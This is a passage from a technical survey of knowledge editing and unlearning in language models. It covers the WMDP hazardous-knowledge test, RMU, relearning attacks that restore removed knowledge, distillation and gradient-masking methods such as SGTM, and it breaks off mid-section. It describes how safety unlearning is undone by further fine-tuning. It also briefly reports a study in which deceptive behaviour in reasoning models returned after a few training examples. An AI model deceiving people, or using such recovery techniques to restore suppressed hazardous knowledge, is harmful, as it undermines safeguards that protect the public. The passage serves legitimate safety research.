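GLIME trains on each new fact together with a few earlier edits, and keeps the new weight changes at right angles to earlier ones. It also trains the model to prefer good answers to bad ones on unrelated prompts. Without this preference training, Llama still gave the new answer to 82.6% of edited questions, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Many apparent failures to store a fact may therefore be failures to use it. Even with the full method, the model changed most of its answers to unrelated questions and usually failed when it had to combine facts.

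Other papers report far longer runs, but their comparisons are less informative. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests StableEdit on up to 2 million edits. After 500,000, StableEdit outperformed an earlier method called UltraEdit on three models, but that doesn't show that the edited models remained reliable. *HiEdit* (2026), which edits different layers for different facts, gives examples of good answers after 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, while other methods often produced broken text or lost early edits.

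At the other extreme, *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether edited models could use new facts while following instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score of its method, RoSE, fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. RoSE was not designed for long runs of edits, but the result shows how much the apparent limit on the number of edits depends on the test.

### Can an edit be both local and general?

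In a doctoral thesis, Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that no method can avoid the trade-off. According to its theorem, no edit can be both perfectly local and perfectly general once a model has more features than dimensions. The theorem models the store of facts as a single d × d matrix that turns n keys into n values. The keys have random overlaps of about 1/√d, and α = n/d is greater than 1. An edit that changes one value by an amount s must then disturb the other values by at least, on average,

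(c/√d) × s × (1 − 1/α)

where c is a constant close to 1.

The core of the argument is sound, as the three directions at 120 degrees from the first section show. They add up to zero, so C = −A − B, and WC = −WA − WB for any matrix W. Changing the output for C therefore changes the output for A or B. The proof applies to any linear store with more keys than dimensions, and it doesn't involve layers, addition or a shared stream.

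It also doesn't apply directly to the matrices that ROME and MEMIT edit, because the keys to those matrices have passed through the MLP block's neurons. If three neurons read the directions A, B and C and apply ReLU, the three keys become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An editor can then change the output for C without changing the stored values for A and B, even though the stream has only two dimensions. Later blocks may still misread the new output.

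Guo estimates α at about 2.1 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which implies some 8,600 features for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. The keys that editors use have 11,008 dimensions, one for each neuron in an MLP block, so by this estimate the features don't outnumber the dimensions of the keys. The real number of features could be much higher, but there is no single correct count. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, whether a layer holds more features than dimensions depends on which features one lists, how much error one tolerates and how one reads them out.

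The theorem also uses "general" in an unusually narrow sense, requiring only that the edited key produce exactly the new value. A reworded question would normally produce a somewhat different key, which the proof doesn't cover.

Guo uses the theorem to derive a limit of about 13 edits for Llama 2 7B, after which developers should retrain the model instead. To get this figure, Guo adds up the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way. But the proof treats edits as independent, with a variance that grows in proportion to their number. That variance and the same constants would give a limit of about 85 edits.

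The thesis does report experiments that match its predictions. After 15 ROME edits, Llama 2 retained 84.1% of 5,000 unrelated facts, and after 50 it retained 58.1%. The predicted budgets were close to the observed ones in several other models. But Guo set the tolerated disturbance at the level where Llama 2 began to lose facts, so the match for that model partly follows from that choice. The experiments also used only ROME and MEMIT. Guo's conclusion that no engineering trick can get around the limit is hard to reconcile with the general abilities that Qwen3 kept after 10,000 edits.

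A more modest trade-off does seem real, between changing the answer to a reworded question and preserving the answer to a question about a similar subject. Both questions can have keys close to the edited one, and separating such close keys takes a large weight change, however many dimensions the stream has. The same is true of the related facts that JNO plans for.

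## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and its return after fine-tuning

Unlearning should leave a model without an answer, whereas an edit replaces one answer with another. Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set, the data whose content developers want to remove, and its behavior on the retain set would not change. Developers could achieve this by training a new model without the forget set, but that usually costs too much. They fine-tune the existing model instead, and the removed knowledge tends to return after a little further training. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train those.

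### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has become the usual test of hazardous knowledge. The conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25%.

The questions are meant to be harmless themselves. Experts wrote them about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of hazardous knowledge, then removed anything sensitive, and withheld 122 biosecurity questions for this reason. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with an early version of the method described below, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the withheld ones.

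To unlearn this knowledge, developers train the model on a forget set of related text, such as biology papers, rather than on the questions themselves. The effect has to carry over to questions the model hasn't seen.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which acts directly on the residual stream. It picks one layer and a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. It then fine-tunes the model to reduce the sum of two losses:

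forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h(t) is the stream at token t after the chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the same vector in the original model. The forget loss pushes the stream towards a vector of length c, which is long and unrelated to the text. The retain loss, weighted by α, keeps the stream close to h₀(t) on the retain set. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

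The two losses conflict when a hazardous token and a harmless one look alike to these layers. If the layers can't tell the two apart and both are equally common, the best compromise for both is

h = (c·u + αh₀) / (1 + α)

With α = 1, the result is halfway between the original vector and the random one, so the harmless token is disrupted as much as the hazardous one.

| Model | WMDP biology questions | WMDP cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
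|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell almost to guessing level, and its general knowledge hardly changed. But it also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which does little to help the model distinguish ordinary virology from the hazardous kind. Li and colleagues had collected text closer to the hazardous subjects to help with this, but RMU worked better without it, apparently because training on such text retaught the model some of the removed knowledge.

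In 2024, simple classifiers trained on the activations of models unlearned with RMU did only slightly better than guessing on WMDP questions. This suggested that RMU might erase knowledge, but activations reflect only what the model computes on a prompt, and the weights can still contain knowledge that the model no longer uses.

### Noise in the stream

RMU's effect on the stream is fairly crude. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, RMU trains the Zephyr model to add a large, meaningless vector ("junk" in the note) to the stream on hazardous prompts. The stream changes abruptly and becomes much longer at the point where RMU applies its loss, and the model then produces gibberish.

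This vector probably outweighs the other contributions, much as the edited layers' contributions did after thousands of MEMIT edits. The earlier layers' contributions are still part of the sum. When the researchers cancelled the added vector, the model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of its lost score on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

The rest of the loss may come from useful output that RMU overwrote. RMU's code changes what MLP neurons write but not what they read, so a neuron that detects hazardous content may now write junk in place of something useful. Cancelling the junk doesn't bring the old output back. The researchers tested this explanation, but their results were inconclusive.

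### Raising the loss instead

Other methods target the model's answers rather than its residual stream. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set badly by raising the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. This loss has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point and keeps changing weights that other knowledge depends on. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) compared RMU with LLMU, a gradient ascent method. Removing biology from Zephyr raised its perplexity on ordinary web text from 7.9 to 10.3 with RMU and to about 2 billion with LLMU. Later methods limit this damage. NPO (negative preference optimization) makes smaller updates once an answer has become unlikely, and *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) stops training the model to forget a token as soon as the model is uncertain enough about it.

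### Telling suppression from erasure

In an ordinary relearning test, a model that answers correctly after more training on the forget set may simply have learned the answers again from that training. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem.

They start from a strict definition of erasure. Suppose the fact to remove is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Call the right answer Y and the weights after unlearning U(θ). The fact is gone only if

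I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights would have turned out no different, apart from chance, if the right answer had been the other year.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They randomly split the facts to be unlearned into two groups, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. Then they train the model further on T alone and test it on V. The facts are independent of each other. For example, one dataset contains the years of major twentieth-century events, and knowing the date of one event is little help in guessing the date of another. If the model can answer questions about V after training only on T, the answers must still have been in its weights. The unlearning had suppressed them, and training on T removed the suppression for both groups.

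The check that the facts in T don't reveal those in V used invented names with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of these names was trained on the birth years of some of them and got at most 31.2% of the others right, not far above guessing.

On Llama 3 8B, they tested RMU, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. They measured

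recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same training)

For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, most of the removed dates came back.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, 88% of that would be about 57%. A model with no trace of the facts would still score 25% by guessing. Measured from that baseline, about 80% of the knowledge would have returned.

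The test can show that knowledge was suppressed, but it can't prove that it was erased. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not uncover V. Deeb and Roger tried a difficult case. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, then only the second half to hide some of the birthdays while still giving the others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but the test brought it back to 83%. The first half had not changed since it learned the birthdays, so in this case the later layers were suppressing knowledge that the earlier ones still held.

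Invented facts can also make unlearning look better than it is. When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, but high for RMU. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be stored more superficially and be easier to remove than those learned in the original training.

### Recovery without any of the removed facts

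Doshi and Stickland found that knowledge can return even when the new training has nothing to do with it. They trained unlearned models on general web text and tested them on the WMDP biology questions again:

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
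| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |

General web text contains some biology, but it's very unlikely to have taught the models the specialist facts they had lost. Scores far below 25% also show that the unlearned models were mostly failing to answer. When the Llama model treated with LLMU answered, it was right 59% of the time, even before the extra training. When the RMU version answered, it was right only 30% of the time, which fits the idea that RMU disrupts the model's internal processing and not just its willingness to answer.

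*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a newer study, also reports that the methods that looked best before relearning usually had the most of their effect reversed by it. RMU left Zephyr scoring near guessing level, and relearning raised the score by 27.8 percentage points. A recovered score doesn't always mean that the knowledge has returned, though. In one case, unlearning had broken the model altogether, and further training partly repaired its general abilities.

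### Sentence structure

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the return of unlearned knowledge depends more on the form of the sentences in the new training text than on their topic. They re-examined a benchmark that had supported the common explanation, that knowledge returns when the new text covers a related topic, and found that models had been trained for more steps on the more relevant texts. With equal numbers of steps, most of the difference between more and less relevant texts disappeared. Meaningless placeholder text restored a model's knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

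The researchers then ran a more controlled test with Llama 2 7B and a set of fictitious authors. They had the model unlearn ten of the authors, then tried to recover those authors' full names by training it further on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked for other details about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors. The second set was more similar to the removed questions (0.45 against 0.23, where 1 means identical), and training on it recovered more of the names for all three unlearning methods tested. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered none of the names, while training on the second soon restored them.

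The likely reason is that the removed answers all began with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning lowered the probability of this opening much more than that of the name itself. Training on other answers with the same opening made the opening likely again, and the model then produced the name.

The remedy was to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The model then had to forget the names because there was no common opening to suppress. After 50 steps of unlearning, the names no longer came back, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. But the authors' details had been added by fine-tuning, so given Deeb and Roger's findings, the remedy may work less well on facts from the original training.

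The weakness came from the loss, which rewards making any word of an answer unlikely, and from a forget set that repeated the same wording, neither of which depends on the residual stream.

### Changes in the busiest directions

Another explanation concerns which directions unlearning changes. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In language models, a few components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

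Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied this analysis to the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components and left the minor ones nearly untouched. Relearning then reversed the changes to the dominant components, often by more than 90%, but reversed far less of the change in the minor ones. In a simplified model of training, they derived the share of a change that relearning reverses:

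share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, T is the amount of relearning, and c is a constant. When relearning has reversed 90% of a change to one component, it has reversed only about 2% of an equal change to a component with one hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, a method they call MCU. They combined it with an older method, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates. They used both with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains MLP blocks to write something perpendicular to what they wrote before. The table gives accuracy on a filtered version of the WMDP biology questions, using Deeb and Roger's test:

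| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9% | 47.6% | 63.7% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

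With the best combination, accuracy after relearning was close to guessing, and the model lost less than one point on MMLU. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% with this combination and 54.6% with plain RMU. But MCU by itself hardly helped, and most of the improvement in MLP Breaking came from CIR.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, found that the dominant components on biology text correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and common words such as "the", while the minor ones respond to specialist content. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the forget set's 50 strongest components accounted for 36% of the variation on the retain set. Between 33 and 41% of the analysed change from existing unlearning methods fell in these 50 directions, as did 34% of the change from relearning. Unlearning that concentrates on these directions therefore damages general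 knowledge and is easy to undo.

RepSelect weakens the strongest directions in each weight update, which cuts the share of the update in its top 50 directions to about 6%. AlphaEdit uses a similar idea to protect existing facts from edits, but in RepSelect avoiding the strongest directions also makes the change last longer. In tests on three models and five datasets, the drop in the probability of the removed answers that remained after relearning was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods. These ratios may overstate the benefit, because relearning often erased nearly all of the older methods' effect, so even a modest lasting drop is many times larger. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within 1 to 2% of the original.

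A method can also move the weights a long way without removing any knowledge. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), random noise moved the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly eight times as far as RMU did, but the model still scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions. A measure of how an update lines up with the forget and retain sets predicted durability better than distance did in the paper's experiments. With the method that ranked highest on this measure, Zephyr's score rose only from 34.4% to 37.6% after further training on retain data, compared with a rise from 27.0% to 42.4% with RMU. But the more durable method had removed less to begin with, since the original model scored 44.6%, and it lowered the MMLU score by about five points.

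### Methods that train against relearning

Some methods add a step to unlearning that makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds one to NPO on Zephyr. After relearning with 60 examples, the model scored 36% on the biology questions. With NPO alone it scored 63%, about the same as before any unlearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a further training stage to RMU on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Less of the removed knowledge came back after either harmful or harmless fine-tuning, and the model also learned an unrelated new task better, so resistance to relearning doesn't have to make a model harder to train in general.

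The protection can still fail suddenly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a method for removing deception, a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. In the reasoning model QwQ, about 4% of test answers were deceptive after relearning with ten examples, but about 84% were after relearning with 25. In another model, R1, the protection still halved the deception at 25 examples.

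Results also depend on how thoroughly testers try to recover the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier method, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful content. After a wide search over training settings, they got the same accuracy from the protected model as from the original. The best results of late 2026 come from different models and tests, so they don't establish which method is best. But they show that much of the weakness found in 2024 was avoidable without changing the architecture.

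### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model whose outputs no longer show some knowledge has also lost it from its weights. They trained one small transformer on English and Korean and a second, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the first model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they taught both models Korean, the first learned it much faster, so its weights must have kept something useful that its outputs no longer showed.

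They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle. This model learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. All three models had the same architecture and gave nearly the same outputs before relearning, so the difference in speed came from the weights each copy started from.

In practice, developers have no oracle, but they can distill an unlearned model, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs. The new model learns what the unlearned model still does but mostly doesn't acquire the suppressed knowledge, because that knowledge doesn't show in the outputs. In tests of unlearning Korean and of unlearning multiplication and division, distilled models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models themselves, and some came close to a model trained without the forget set. Their resistance depended on how well the original model had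 been unlearned. In the arithmetic test, RMU had damaged addition and subtraction and left some multiplication and division intact, and models distilled from that one resisted relearning less well.

Distillation into an entirely new network costs a great deal of computing. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which only partly resets the unlearned model before the copying:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

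With α at 0, the network doesn't change. As α approaches 1, little of the old network remains, so the model becomes more resistant to relearning but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

Results on WMDP were weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, UNDO made biology and cybersecurity knowledge slower to return, but accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between lasting removal and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A company that already distills its models to make them cheaper to run could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

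### The stream or the objective

RMU adds its noise through the residual stream. A few layers can write a vector with a large norm that every later block reads, while everything the earlier layers wrote remains in the sum. RMU's forget loss rewards this because it depends only on the stream at one layer and is low when the stream there is close to the random vector. The loss can therefore fall without removing knowledge from the weights in any other layer.

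But noise in the stream can't be the general reason knowledge returns, because LLMU doesn't target the stream and its removed knowledge came back just as completely. The methods all start from weights that contain the knowledge and stop once some output or activation looks right. Lee and colleagues' copies show that a transformer with an ordinary shared stream can lack the suppressed knowledge if its weights start from scratch.

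The dominant components are weaker evidence that the shared stream hinders unlearning than they may seem. The formula for how much relearning reverses uses only the variance of the activations, and any network that processes related texts will have some directions that vary more than others, whether its layers add their outputs or replace them. A shared stream could make the problem worse by giving many blocks the same high-variance directions, but none of these experiments compares a model that has a shared stream with one that lacks it.

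Overlapping directions cause side effects in unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes a version of RMU that pushes the stream towards a direction linked to truthfulness instead of a random one. The models still unlearned, but they also did better on a test of truthful answers, so later blocks evidently read the added vector as meaningful information. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that removing one entity, such as a person or a brand, can damage the model's knowledge of another whose internal vectors point in nearly the same direction, even if the two seem unrelated. They could restore most of the damaged knowledge while keeping the requested entities suppressed. The two could therefore still be separated despite the overlap, and the repair needed no change to the stream.

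## Knowledge placed in known weights: LACUNA and SGTM

In the unlearning tests so far, nobody knew exactly which weights held the knowledge. A method could have failed because the shared stream made clean removal impossible or because the method changed the wrong weights. Several recent experiments separate these explanations by restricting in advance which weights can learn a subject, in otherwise ordinary transformers with a shared stream. If removal works once the location is known, the stream alone doesn't prevent it.

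### Writing personal data into scattered weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained two open OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, to memorize the personal details of invented people, including email addresses, cities of birth, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group a mask, a list of the weights that training on its profiles could change. Each mask contained a random 5% of the eligible weights, and no two masks overlapped. The embeddings, normalization layers and last two blocks were not eligible.

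They mixed text and questions about these people with ordinary text and continued the models' training. For text about a person in a given group, the update to each weight used

masked gradient = m × gradient

where m is 1 if the weight is in that group's mask and 0 otherwise. Ordinary text could change every weight. The models also used all their weights to process every text, so a mask limited where a model could learn a profile, not which weights it needed to recall one.

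A mask of 5% was about the smallest that worked, since neither model memorized the profiles to a usable degree with 1% or 2%. Even at 5%, the models memorized fewer profiles than they did without a mask, but their general abilities hardly suffered.

A neuron that reads a stream of 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 reading weights, and on average about 205 of them belong to each group. All six groups therefore share the same neurons, attention heads and stream, so these masks are not modules in the ordinary sense. In an early test, Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized about equally well with either kind.

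### How precisely unlearning methods find the weights

The researchers then made the models unlearn profiles from three of the groups and keep those from the other three. They scored precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forgotten groups' masks changed more than a randomly chosen weight outside them. For example, if three weights inside changed by 5, 3 and 1, and two outside changed by 2 and 0, the inside weight changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 0.83. A perfect method scores 1, and one that ignores where the knowledge is stored scores 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues measured change in several ways and reported each method's highest score.

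They tested AlphaEdit and two unlearning methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which components to train. They also built OracleGrad, a simple version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. It receives the right masks and changes only the weights in them. The table shows the results for email addresses:

| Method | Precision, 1B model | Forgotten tokens still right, 1B | Kept tokens right, 1B | Forgotten tokens still right, 7B | Change in MMLU score, 7B |
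|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

None of the three existing methods was much more precise than chance on either model. AlphaEdit damaged the kept profiles about as much as the forgotten ones. SimNPO removed most of the addresses but lowered the 7B model's general knowledge score by nearly 29 points. On the 7B model, MemFlex looks as good as OracleGrad except in its confidence about the kept profiles. Its most likely tokens for those profiles were still right, but the probability it gave to the full answers had fallen to almost zero, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad.

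The precision test puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Like ROME, AlphaEdit builds its changes from rank-one matrices, so it can't target individual weights scattered at random through a matrix. It might do better in a model that stores facts in whole neurons.

Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten details. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on details it had memorized about other invented people, which had not been targeted for unlearning, and then prompted it 200 times for each of 100 forgotten profiles. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad. Precision seems to help make forgetting last, but an imprecise method can sometimes resist recovery too.

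### How much the known location explains

OracleGrad's result is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the sharing hypothesis. The forgotten and kept profiles shared the residual stream and even neurons, yet a crude method could remove the forgotten profiles with little harm to the kept ones.

The task was easier than most real ones, though. Nothing else the models had learned depended on these people, so the methods had no ripple effects to handle. The forgotten and kept sets always contained different kinds of detail, such as email addresses and licence numbers, because some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same kind. The models also learned the profiles late in training, which may have made them easier to remove, judging by Deeb and Roger's results.

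The comparison also lacks a control for the number of weights changed. OracleGrad could change only the 15% of eligible weights in the three forgotten groups' masks, while SimNPO could change far more. Some of OracleGrad's advantage may come from changing fewer weights rather than from changing the right ones. Running the same method on a random 15% of eligible weights would show how much.

### Searching for the location afterwards

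In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did include a random control in their experiments on ordinary models. They looked for the weight matrices that a task depended on in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, then fine-tuned only those. In an arithmetic test on Mistral, training 800 matrices chosen this way worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random ones. They suggest that the gain came from training fewer weights.

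Their explanation for the failed search is that the important components change during fine-tuning. The set of attention components that mattered for a task changed a lot, while the set of MLP components changed less. A search before training therefore misses some of the components that will matter afterwards, and those stay frozen. Results improved substantially when the researchers instead used components that had become important by the end of an ordinary fine-tuning run. This is useful for diagnosing the failure but awkward as a method, because it requires doing the training first.

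Factual knowledge should be easier to locate, because it depends more on MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues tested this by unlearning the WMDP biology questions. Accuracy fell to 26.4% when they applied unlearning to the located components, 28.4% with randomly chosen components, and 31.5% with the whole model. Locating the components therefore lowered accuracy by only two points more than choosing them at random.

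Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, got a larger benefit by searching for a different stage of recall. They edited models to change their answers about which sport certain athletes play. To choose where to edit, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They then edited the MLP blocks in the layers where accuracy rose fastest, on the theory that these blocks retrieve the fact. Causal tracing instead picks components by their effect on the final answer, which favours components that only pass the fact on to the output.

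Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back when the edit was to components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when it was to the lookup blocks. Both edits trained the same number of weights, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. The difference also qualifies Hase and colleagues' negative result with causal tracing, since they measured only whether the answer changed. But the relearning test was informative for only one of Guo and colleagues' tasks. In the others, the facts returned too easily or hardly at all, wherever the edit was.

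A newer method, LOCUS, searches for whole abilities. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) paired hazardous prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and swapped activations between them, one component at a time. The most important fifth of the components accounted for 47 to 58% of the total effect, depending on the model. In Qwen3 8B, allowing changes to 1% of the weights cut average accuracy on WMDP from 62.1% to 41.2% and preserved 96.1% of the model's general performance. With 5%, accuracy fell slightly further, to 38.8%, and the model kept 91.8% of its general performance.

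Hazardous knowledge in these models is concentrated in the top fifth of components but not confined to them, since about half of the effect lies elsewhere. With enough retraining, the knowledge returned after LOCUS, though more slowly than after other methods.

### Reserving weights before training starts

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid the search by reserving a place for a subject before the model learns anything. Their method, SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking), is a form of gradient routing, in which the label on a training text determines which weights the text can change. In every layer, they reserve one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP block's neurons, out of 4,096 in their largest model. Training then follows three rules:

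| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The first rule keeps the subject out of the rest of the network. The second trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, which should keep later blocks from depending on it. The third lets the model learn from text that a classifier can't label with confidence.

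SGTM separates weights but not residual-stream channels, because the reserved heads and neurons still read from and write to the shared stream. The separation comes from a pressure that acts throughout training, like the connection costs in evolved networks.

The original version of gradient routing masked the gradients of activations, which also disturbed training in the rest of the network. It still let text about the subject to be forgotten change the matrices through which blocks write to the stream. SGTM masks the gradients of the weights instead. When Shilov and colleagues let all text change those matrices again, the model lost more general knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. SGTM closes a path by which knowledge of the subject leaked into shared weights, without changing the stream.

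### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters that left articles out of the training data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

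To make the losses easier to interpret, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve

loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is the amount of training compute and α and β are constants. With this curve, they could translate a model's loss on a subject into the compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well. The first three rows below show how much less that is than the compute actually used:

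| | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Biology tokens needed to relearn biology | 85 million | 92 million | 92 million |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, with a compute penalty of 5 or 6% on general subjects (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models did better on those subjects than an ordinary model because they used the saved compute to train on more general text.

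The damage to neighbouring subjects was much larger. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, SGTM's model did only as well as an ordinary one trained with 38% less compute. Some loss is unavoidable, since even the weak filter caused a 7% loss on the same measure, presumably because biology helps a model to predict medical text. But a 38% loss would be a serious drawback for a developer who wanted to remove biology and keep medicine.

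For the relearning test in the last row, the researchers fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took only 13 million biology tokens after RMU, a seventh of the number needed after SGTM. To check whether SGTM's model relearned slowly just because it was slightly worse overall, they also fine-tuned filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM's model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but its loss fell faster at first, so some of the biology may have been only superficially removed.

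RMU is now a weak baseline, and the more durable unlearning methods of 2026 came too late to be included in this test. The match with filtering matters more, because it shows that a transformer with an ordinary shared stream can lose a subject about as thoroughly as if it had never trained on the articles about it.

### When the labels are wrong

Filtering the training data is simpler than SGTM, and it made the model better at everything except biology and related fields. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models are not organized in a way that suits precise removal of knowledge after training, and filters individual tokens instead. LACUNA and SGTM suggest that this is true of ordinary models, but that training can organize a model so that removal is easier.

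The main argument for SGTM over filtering is that data labels contain errors. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of such text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it would remove more than 8% of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would remove less, but the model would then learn from the hazardous text it missed.

They tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, so the model trained on it without any masking. To measure how much it learned from that text, they trained ordinary models on the English stories plus known amounts of Spanish, and defined

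leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

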